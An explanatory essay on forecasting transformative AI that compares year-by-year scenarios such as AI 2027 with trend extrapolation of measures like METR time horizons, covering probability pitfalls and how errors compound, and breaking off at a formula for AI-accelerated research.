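# Year-by-year scenarios and trend extrapolation as forecasts of transformative AI: how accurate each has been

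## What is being forecast, and two ways to forecast it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Most people who forecast its arrival use one of two methods. Some write a year-by-year scenario in which each year builds on the one before. Others extrapolate a trend by fitting a line to past values of something measurable and extending it to a level they think matters. Both methods produce a date, and judging its accuracy requires knowing what event it refers to.

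### Transformative AI and its stand-ins

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI can meet in any of three ways. It could be capable of everything human scientists do in developing some technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition. It could be capable of doing, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives the transition.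 Karnofsky conceded that this was still "far from precise". Muehlhauser later reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

Nobody can yet mark a forecast of transformative AI right or wrong. No such transition was evident by December 2026, and a forecast of 2035 can't be checked until then. Two of Karnofsky's three tests also depend on what caused the transition, which people tend to settle long afterwards. Forecasters therefore predict when a narrower development will happen, one that should come earlier and that an insider at an AI company could recognise at the time.

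The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of such milestones. The lowest is the Automated Coder (AC), which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) places at the point where the leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI coding tools. Next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Above that is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

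Asking whom a company would rather fire is a thought experiment, but AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also gives each milestone a stricter test. An AC must be as productive by itself, using 5% of the company's computing power, as the human coders would be without AI. A SAR must also match the "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher, using 1% of the computing power. A TED-AI, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. Forecasts from early 2025 often give dates for an older milestone, the superhuman coder (SC), which is harder to reach than AC because it must match a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, each working 30 times faster and each copied 30 times.

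None of these is transformative AI. An AC could exist inside one company for some time before affecting the wider economy, so a forecaster needs further assumptions to get from an AC to transformative AI.

Small changes in wording can move a forecast date by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The 69-year gap is hard to explain. Vaguer forecasts also take more work to check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first defines the phrase precisely enough to test the prediction, then puts the chance that it comes true at around 6%.

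Forecasts are usually also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company deliberately slows development, a late milestone won't count against those forecasts.

### One quantity, forecast twice

Suppose someone measures the longest software job an AI can finish by how many hours it would take a skilled person. In this invented example, the length is one hour at the end of Year 1, two hours at the end of Year 2 and four at the end of Year 3. Two forecasters want to know when it will reach 64 hours, which both think is enough to replace a programmer.

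The trend forecaster notes that the figure has doubled every year and assumes it will keep doubling. The scenario writer asks what people would do in Year 4 with an AI that can handle four-hour jobs, writes down the answer, and then does the same for Year 5.

| End of | Fitted line | Written sequence | What the writer supposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 8 hours | 8 hours | Businesses buy the AI; its developer spends the money on chips |
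| Year 5 | 16 hours | 24 hours | The developer's own engineers use it, and research speeds up |
| Year 6 | 32 hours | 96 hours | It runs most of the developer's experiments |
| Year 7 | 64 hours | past the target | |

The trend line reaches 64 hours at the end of Year 7. The scenario reaches it around September of Year 6, about fifteen months earlier. The whole gap comes from the scenario's assumption that AI will speed up AI research. The trend line includes this effect only to the extent that it was already present in Years 1 to 3.

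The scenario writer has also made claims about sales, chips and working habits, which other people can check long before the 64-hour date. The trend forecaster has given them only one number a year to check. But anyone with the same three measurements can recalculate the trend line and get the same forecast, while they couldn't reproduce the scenario that way.

Real forecasts rarely use one method alone. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known year-by-year scenario, drew on trend extrapolations as well as war games and expert feedback, and the AI Futures Project's supporting *Timelines Forecast* took its main measure from the evaluator METR's trend line. Trend forecasters, in turn, must choose a threshold that the trend itself doesn't supply. The 64 hours in the example was arbitrary. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the length of task he thought an AC must handle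 from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If task length keeps doubling every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about half a year.

### The measures

The oldest measure of AI progress is the benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of test questions or tasks that a model gets right. Its weakness for forecasting is that it cannot exceed 100%. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and scores become uninformative before they reach 100%. In a toy model in the essay *A benchmark is a sensor*, estimating an AI's general capability from a score of 95% on one test gives a margin of error of 4 points, compared with 0.75 points for a score in the test's sensitive range.

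METR's answer is to measure the difficulty of the tasks in human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, going by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. METR times human experts on a large set of software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the AI's chance of success. In simplified form, for a task that takes a human time $t$:

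$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since a task of length $h$ gives $p = 0.5$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. With $\beta = 1$, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

People often misread this number as how long an AI can work unattended. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and was erratic on the rest (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The tasks are tidy, automatically scored and mostly about software, and the human times are those of a capable person new to the project. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed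 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. METR is running short of suitable long tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warned that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

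The research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with saturation differently, by merging scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Many models have scores on several of the benchmarks, so a statistical model can estimate which benchmarks are harder and give more credit for doing well on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, found that capability on this scale had risen in a roughly straight line over time, even though the calculation didn't use dates. The units are arbitrary, so only differences in points are meaningful. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (on its medium setting) at 150, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

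*Effective compute* describes what goes into a model. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer of them, so Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* adjusts the physical number of operations for algorithmic progress. If a new method needs a third of the computation for the same performance, a training run of unchanged size has three times the effective compute. This is somewhat circular, because "the same performance" already presupposes a measure of capability. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this and calls it "increasingly fraught" to treat training computation as one number that determines capability. Its model links effective compute to ECI by assuming that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points.

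*Uplift* is the factor by which AI help speeds up a kind of work, so coders with an uplift of 2 work twice as fast with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so forecasters track the growth of uplift minus 1. Anthropic's staff surveys showed coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. These figures are employees' own estimates and are probably too high. Speeding up coders or researchers also doesn't speed up overall progress by the same factor, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as people. Lifland and colleagues therefore treat a 1.7-fold acceleration of all progress as a much larger change than staff becoming 1.7 times as productive.

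Most of these quantities grow by multiplication, and the usual way to state the speed is the *doubling time*. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than tripling each year. On an ordinary graph such a curve lies flat for years and then goes almost straight up. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so that 4 to 8 takes as much room as 32 to 64, and steady doubling becomes a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler. The sum behind the ruler is short:

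$$\text{time to target} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{present value}}\right)$$

In the invented example, going from 4 hours to 64 takes four doublings of a year each. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the line bends upwards even on a logarithmic graph, and forecasters call the growth *superexponential*. A logarithmic graph also makes big misses look small. A forecast of 32 hours when the truth is 64 appears only slightly below the line.

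### The most likely date and the median date

A milestone that has not happened yet can't arrive earlier than tomorrow, but it can arrive decades late. Forecasts of its date therefore tend to have a hump in the near future and a long tail to the right. Here is an invented one:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Years 5–10 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival | 10% | 22% | 14% | 11% | 25% | 18% |
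| Chance it has arrived by then | 10% | 32% | 46% | 57% | 82% | – |

The most likely single year, the *mode*, is Year 2. The *median*, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, is in Year 4. Someone with this forecast can write a scenario in which the milestone arrives in Year 2, call it their best guess, and also believe there is a 68% chance that it will arrive later.

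Real forecasts can be far more lopsided. In August 2026 Lifland put a 10% chance on an AC by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The 50% date is about two and a half years after the 10% date but more than forty years before the 90% date.

The title year of *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, or most likely year, for AI that can do almost everything, and their medians were later. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their forecast. Four of the newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, had compared the old mode with the output of a new model run with median settings. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects the comparison. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Running a model once with every setting at its median gives yet another date,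 which can differ considerably from the median of many runs.

### Three meanings of "accurate"

Suppose that in the invented example the AI can handle 48-hour jobs at the end of Year 6. The line's forecast for that date was 32 hours, too low by a factor of 1.5. The written sequence's forecast was 96 hours, too high by a factor of 2. The line was therefore more accurate, judged by the value at a given date.

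The two forecasts can also be scored by the date they gave for a particular value. The trend line would have reached 48 hours seven months after the AI did, while the scenario reached it six months before, in the middle of Year 6. The scenario is slightly more accurate on this test because its curve was so steep by then that a large error in hours amounted to a small error in months. Scenario authors tend to favour this way of scoring and often express it as a *pace multiplier*, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. The scenario took two and a half years from the last measurement to reach 48 hours and the AI took three, so the multiplier is about 0.83.

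The third sense concerns probabilities. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if things to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports her January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. If she is well calibrated, about 60% of her ranges between the 20th and 80th percentiles should contain the true value. One range is very little evidence of calibration, and a dozen forecasts about AI in the same year aren't independent, since one unexpectedly good model can make them all wrong. The measurement may also be too imprecise to show whether the true value fell within her range. The model that made Cotra revisit her forecast that March had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence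 interval from 5.3 to 66. A year-by-year scenario is a single story, so calibration doesn't apply to it unless it comes with a probability.

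## How a year-by-year scenario is written and how probable it is

A scenario's probability depends on how many separate things have to happen for it to come true, and a year-by-year scenario usually adds more with each year.

### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo described how to write a year-by-year scenario in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a scenario he published more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The writer starts with a history of 2022, then conditions on it, which means treating everything in it as having happened, and writes a history of 2023. The writer then does the same for 2024 and each later year.

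His last two entries show how one year's events depend on the previous year's. In 2025 an AI learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. In 2026 companies use the same technology to build AI assistants that can do paid work.

He wrote forwards because most authors pick an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events aren't heading for an ending. Writing this way can also raise questions that nobody has asked yet. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he recalled that he only thought about how chatbots would answer questions about their own feelings because he had reached that part of the story.

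The procedure also has a weakness, which he admitted at the time. At numerous points he found what he had written implausible, couldn't think of anything better, and moved on. He then built the later years on those passages. Other people provided some check. The scenario grew out of an event with two planned rounds, described in *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Participants would write future histories and then criticise the implausible parts of each other's, for instance by asking whether the US government would have acted by then.

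Kokotajlo meant to continue his 2021 scenario to "singularity/extinction/utopia", but he published only as far as 2026. *AI 2027* does reach an ending. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that the 2021 scenario took him roughly two months of half-time work, while *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until the story ended, and then threw the draft away and started again.

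AI 2027 says it was written without aiming for any particular ending. But the second attempt came after the first had already shown one way the story could end, which must have made it harder to write without an ending in mind. The "slowdown" ending is a partial exception, since it was added to show a more hopeful outcome and so is closer to a story worked out backwards from its ending.

For the scenario's events up to the end of 2026, the authors relied heavily on straight trend lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 they assumed that AI would be speeding up AI research, so they adjusted the trends upwards. From that point they also paused the writing to run war games, about 25 in all, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. They considered using one game's events as the scenario itself, but ended up writing their own and borrowing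 ideas from the games.

In one game the players had their AIs invent a reliable lie detector. Two rival countries could then check that each other's leaders were keeping a treaty. The US president could also test his officials for loyalty, which ended in a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before that game.

The third input was feedback from more than 100 people, mostly on a draft from December 2024. Some guesses were out of date before publication. For example, an early version predicted that SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would become law, but it didn't. Scott Alexander, a blogger, then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

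### What the authors committed themselves to

The authors said their goal was predictive accuracy, and they put in numbers so that people could later judge who had been right. *AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its models Agent-1 and Agent-2. Some of its dated claims are:

| Period | Claim |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain is building datacentres that can train a model with about a thousand times GPT-4's computation |
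| Early 2026 | AI assistance makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster |
| Mid 2026 | China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company is about six months behind |
| Late 2026 | The stock market has risen 30% in the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |

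"50% faster" means that researchers with AI make as much progress in a week as they would in a week and a half without it, including the time experiments take to run.

Some of these claims matter much more to the story than others. It would hardly change if the protest drew 2,000 people. But if AI didn't speed up research, the events of 2027 wouldn't happen as described, because in that year AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. AI 2027 gives a plausible range for this stretch of up to about five times faster or slower, or from ten weeks to five years, which would last until the end of 2031. The stretch could therefore end almost ten months early or four years late. When several such stretches follow one another, this asymmetry makes the median finishing date later than the date in the story.

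The authors' medians were later than 2027. Alexander explained on the day of publication, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the runaway stage when AI rapidly improves AI) had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept the original timeline because he still considered 2027 the most likely year, and also because it "would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning a chance of about one in five that things would move at least that quickly. That figure covers only the pace, and requiring the story's other events, such as the theft and the protest, to happen as well can only lower the probability.

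### Multiplying the years

Suppose a scenario covers five years, and each year has a 70% chance of going as written if all the earlier ones did. The chance that the whole story comes true is the product:

$$P(Y_1 \ldots Y_5) = P(Y_1)\,P(Y_2 \mid Y_1)\cdots P(Y_5 \mid Y_1 \ldots Y_4) = 0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

Every step is much more likely than not, and yet the odds are about five to one that the story goes wrong somewhere.

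Even 70% is too high for a year described in detail. If each year contains ten claims, and each claim has a 90% chance of being right given everything before it, the chance that every claim is right is about 35% for one year and 0.5% for all five. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small".

A story that improbable can still be the best guess. A weighted coin that lands heads 70% of the time will give five heads in a row only 17% of the time, but no other sequence of five flips is as likely. Similarly, Kokotajlo expected events to diverge quickly from his 2021 scenario, and he claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible.

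### Why a detailed story feels likely

People often don't do this multiplication, and added detail can make them think a story more likely when it has become less so. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this the *conjunction fallacy*. The rule it breaks is that two things can't both happen more often than one of them does:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

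Their best-known test describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and once joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Statistical training helped somewhat, as 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake when rating both statements on a scale. Medical expertise didn't help. Practising physicians made the same mistake 91% of the time on average when ranking a patient's likely symptoms.

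The experiments on forecasts come closer to scenario writing. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in 1983. Those asked about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people gave it an average chance of 2.2%. Those asked about a Californian earthquake causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 gave an average of 3.1%. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts and many of them users of scenarios. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance that this would happen and Russia would also invade Poland, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

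The analysts in Istanbul can be partly defended. None of them saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that hadn't occurred to the others. If so, their higher estimate was better informed. This defence doesn't apply to the Linda answers, where the same person compared both statements. Readers of a scenario can also still be misled, because they are always in the position of the group that read about Poland. They see one route to an outcome in vivid detail, without the many routes to something else.

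Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied the lesson to futurists in *Burdensome Details*, where he interrupts an imagined forecast of an arms race to ask, "how do you know it will be China?" *AI 2027* also names China and gives reasons for doing so, but they need to be strong enough to justify the added detail.

### Tetlock's experiments with scenarios

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether working through many scenarios makes experts more accurate. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected forecasts from political experts over almost 20 years. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules that predicted that recent patterns would continue were more accurate than the experts. Among the experts, those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily ("foxes") did better than those who applied one big theory to everything ("hedgehogs").

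In one exercise, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, experts gave probabilities for whether Canada would break up, and these added up to 100%, as they should. The experts then gave a probability to each of a branching set of more specific futures, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes.

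Collins reports that when the experts scaled their probabilities back down to 100%, the foxes didn't return to their original answers, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. An invented example shows how that can happen. Someone gives a 75% chance that a country stays together and 25% that it splits. They then imagine five ways it could split and give each one 12%. The split now has 60%, and the total is 135%. After scaling back to 100%, the split has a 44% chance, up from 25%, only because they pictured more versions of it.

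The economist Bryan Caplan adds, in a summary for Econlib (2006), that Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. The experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, and this effect was strongest among foxes who specialised in the country concerned. The result is worrying for AI scenarios because the people who write them tend to be open-minded and know the subject well.

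Still, none of these experiments is quite the same as writing *AI 2027*. The Istanbul scenarios were a sentence long, and Tetlock's experts assigned probabilities to many short branches, whereas Kokotajlo and his team spent months on one main story. His median moved a year further away during that time, when it should have come closer if the work had made 2027 seem increasingly likely to him. But he is only one person, and the AI news he was following may also have affected his median.

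### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive, from the "free-for-all" of the early campaign to the "endgame" at the convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

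In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this case to describe three mistakes. The most important is failing to condition each stage's probability properly on the earlier stages. The probability for stage five should assume that Trump has already won four times, in which case he is a much stronger candidate than he looked in August. Yudkowsky thinks that people who know this in principle still adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their estimates less than living through one.

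The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a scenario writer doesn't know whether AI progress is going to be fast or slow and thinks the two equally likely. If it is fast, each year has a 90% chance of going as written. If it is slow, each has 50%. The first year then has a 70% chance, but every year that comes true is evidence that progress is fast:

| | Chance of this year, if the earlier ones came true | Chance of the story so far | Story so far at a constant 70% |
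|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Year 2 | 76% | 53% | 49% |
| Year 3 | 81% | 43% | 34% |
| Year 4 | 84% | 36% | 24% |
| Year 5 | 87% | 31% | 17% |

Someone who kept using 70% would make the story seem only about half as likely as it is.

The second mistake Yudkowsky identifies is treating a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Trump, who collected so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight of the sixth never took place. The third mistake is habitually choosing moderate probabilities. Six stages at 50% each give a combined probability of 1.6%, but at 80% they give 26% and at 90% they give 53%. A forecaster who thinks 90% sounds overconfident can therefore make almost anything look impossible by listing enough stages.

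Yudkowsky's example doesn't show how common these mistakes are, because he chose one striking case after the surprise had happened. He also grants that a low initial figure for Trump might not have been crazy. Some readers objected to calling the method a fallacy. One who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. The equation is correct and gives a bad answer only when someone puts bad numbers into it.

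Later steps can also be harder to predict than earlier ones, even after everything before them has come true. In reply to a reader, Thane (2025), Kokotajlo wrote that *AI 2027* felt more speculative to him than his 2021 scenario had. The 2021 scenario mostly continued existing trends in capability, while *AI 2027* does that for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion, which has no precedent. If the scenario's predictions for 2026 come true, readers should become more confident in its predictions for 2027, but that confidence starts lower than it did for 2026.

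Citing the multiple-stage fallacy is therefore a good reply to anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* and concludes that transformative AI is very unlikely. Most of those steps aren't needed for transformative AI, which could arrive without a theft by China or a protest in Washington. The reply is a much weaker defence of the story itself, because every step has to happen for the story to come true. Only the points about conditioning and about reluctance to assign very high probabilities still apply. Even in the table above, which allows for fast progress, the story has less than a one in three chance of coming true.

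### Close without being true

Kokotajlo's answer to the low probability is that a scenario doesn't have to come true in every detail to be worth writing. He expects many similarities between *AI 2027* and what happens. This is reasonable, because a scenario with five independent yearly parts, each 70% likely, has a 17% chance of getting all five right but a 53% chance of getting at least four right.

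His Diplomacy story was a near miss. AI agents arrived at about the time he had expected, but he told Collier that he had been "totally wrong" about the route. Companies trained the agents on coding, mathematics and web research, not on board games.

This reply needs a standard for what counts as close, or nearly any scenario will pass. In 2021 Kokotajlo proposed that anyone who thought his errors reflected badly on him should produce an equally detailed scenario they had written that same year and show that it was more accurate. That is fair to a writer who took the risk of being specific, but it doesn't tell a reader how much to rely on the scenario, because so few people write them that even the best could be poor. Comparing the pace of events with the pace in the scenario is a firmer test.

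A scenario's closeness to what happened also doesn't resolve the problem that Tetlock and Tversky and Kahneman found. Their experiments tested how a story affects the probabilities people assign, and a story that is roughly right can still leave its readers far too sure of it. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating its probability.

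Kokotajlo agreed with Sun's worry about false certainty and said he hoped more people would write scenarios, so that readers could see a tree of possible futures. His team held a contest that drew about 15 entries, most of them poor. But Tetlock also gave his experts a tree of possible futures, and their probabilities rose to a total of 158%. Anyone who wants to assign probabilities to several AI scenarios would do better to write down the chance of the outcome before reading any of them, and then make the probabilities of the branches add up to it.

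## How error builds up along a chain of annual projections

Calling each year of a scenario right or wrong ignores the size of the error. Most years in a real forecast will be off by some amount, and since each year starts where the last one ended, the error carries over into every later year. How quickly the total error grows depends mainly on whether the yearly errors are in the same direction or cancel out.

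### Shocks and growth-rate errors

Counting growth in doublings (a logarithm to base 2) lets us add the growth of successive years. A time horizon that goes from one hour to eight has grown by three doublings.

Suppose the horizon really grows by an average of $g$ doublings a year, while a forecaster assumes $\hat{g}$. Each year also brings a surprise $e_i$, such as a delayed datacentre or an unusually good training method. After $h$ years the forecast misses by

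$$\text{actual} - \text{forecast} = h(g - \hat{g}) + (e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_h)$$

Farmer and Lafond (2015) split forecast errors this way in *How predictable is technological progress?*, a study of the falling costs of 53 technologies.

The first term comes from the growth-rate error. A forecaster who is wrong by $b$ doublings a year makes the same mistake every year, so after $h$ years it comes to $h \times b$. The surprises partly cancel, because some years are better than expected and others worse. If they are independent and each has a typical size (standard deviation) of $s$, their variances add up to $hs^2$, and the typical size of their total is $s\sqrt{h}$. Putting the two together gives

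$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{h^2b^2 + hs^2}$$

If the yearly shocks $s$ are half a doubling and the growth-rate error $b$ is a quarter of a doubling per year, the shocks contribute twice as much error in the first year. After four years each source contributes one doubling, and after 16 years the shocks contribute two while the growth-rate error contributes four. In general, the growth-rate error becomes the larger source after $s^2/b^2$ years. A forecaster can estimate both $b$ and $s$ from the trend's history, although a short history gives poor estimates.

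Population forecasts show how a repeated growth-rate error builds up. *The Accuracy of Population Projections* (Stoto, 1983) compared the US Census Bureau's projections from 1945 to 1970 with what happened. The 1945 projection underestimated growth by 0.86 percentage points a year over its first five years and by 0.90 over thirty. The yearly error hardly changed, but the projected population went from about 4% too low after five years to about 24% too low after thirty.

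The year in which the Bureau made a projection accounted for more than 95% of the variation in these yearly errors, while the length of the projection made no significant difference. In 1945 and 1950 the forecasters missed the baby boom, and once it had begun they didn't expect it to end. Asking more experts wouldn't have fixed this, since the nine earlier projections Stoto lists for the US population in 1970 ranged from 145 to 172 million, and the true figure was 205 million.

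### When one year's error resembles the next

Real yearly errors are often neither independent nor identical. A shortage of chips can slow progress for two or three years, and a new training method can go on producing gains for just as long. If the errors of any two years have a correlation of $\rho$, their typical total is

$$s\sqrt{h + h(h-1)\rho}$$

A correlation of 0 gives the independent case, $s\sqrt{h}$, and a correlation of 1 gives $s \times h$, the same as if the forecaster had the growth rate wrong. With shocks of half a doubling, the total after five years is 1.1 doublings at a correlation of 0, 1.9 at 0.5, and 2.5 at 1.

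The total error also depends on how long the correlation lasts. If each year's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next year's, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, the total error over five years is about 1.7 doublings. Over longer periods, the total goes back to growing with the square root of time, though it stays larger than it would if the yearly errors were independent. If the correlation never fades, the total keeps growing in proportion to time, so in practice it is equivalent to an error in the growth rate.

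Farmer and Lafond found good evidence that cost changes in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. Some of this correlation may come from the data, since many of their yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging can itself create correlation. They also point out that it is easy to construct plausible cases in which errors grow faster than in proportion to time. This happens when the growth rate itself drifts, so a forecaster who is slightly wrong about the first year is more wrong about the second. They didn't need this to explain their 53 technologies, but we should expect it if AI speeds up AI research.

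### Seven months assumed, four months true

Suppose a forecaster starts from a time horizon of one hour and assumes it doubles every seven months, when it actually doubles every four. The forecaster expects 1.71 doublings a year but the actual rate is 3, so the growth-rate error is 1.29 doublings a year.

| After | Forecast | Actual | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 2.4 |
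| 3 years | 35.3 hours | 512 hours | 14.5 |
| 5 years | 380 hours | 32,768 hours | 86 |

The five-year forecast is a job of about ten working weeks, when the true figure is about sixteen working years. Including yearly shocks of half a doubling raises the typical five-year error only from a factor of 86 to a factor of 92.

A mistake of this size is quite possible. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months. The doubling time is 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Someone who preferred the longest record would have assumed seven months, which would have seemed careful at the time.

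Now suppose the forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 1,024 hours, which is ten doublings away. At seven months per doubling, the forecast is 70 months, but the AI gets there in 40, so the forecast date is 30 months late. At month 40, the forecast horizon is only about 52 hours. The same mistake therefore makes the forecast level too low by a factor of nearly 20 and the forecast wait too long by a factor of 1.75.

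The wait until a threshold is the number of doublings needed times the doubling time, so if the doubling time is 75% too long, the wait is too, whether the threshold is ten doublings away or fifty. The level forecast for a given year is the starting level times two raised to the number of doublings by then, so the same mistake multiplies the error again every year. This is why people who check a scenario can often rescale it with a single pace multiplier, even when its figures for a given year are far off.

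Errors in measuring where the trend stands today shift the forecast date even less. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date would change by only around two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each, and the shift is the same for a near threshold as for a distant one. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treats the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about five months. He couldn't test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that might still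 change the doubling time.

Dates are still hard to forecast. An error of thirty months is large for anyone planning around the date, and it grows to sixty if the threshold is twenty doublings away rather than ten. The proportional rule also assumes that growth continues. If progress stalls after eight doublings, the error in a forecast date for the tenth has no limit.

### When AI speeds up AI research

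So far the true growth rate has stayed constant. If better AI speeds up AI research, each doubling makes the next one quicker. The simplest way to describe this is to let the speed rise by a fixed proportion with every doubling. Let $x$ be the number of doublings since today and $g$ today's speed in doublings a year:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g\,e^{kx}$$

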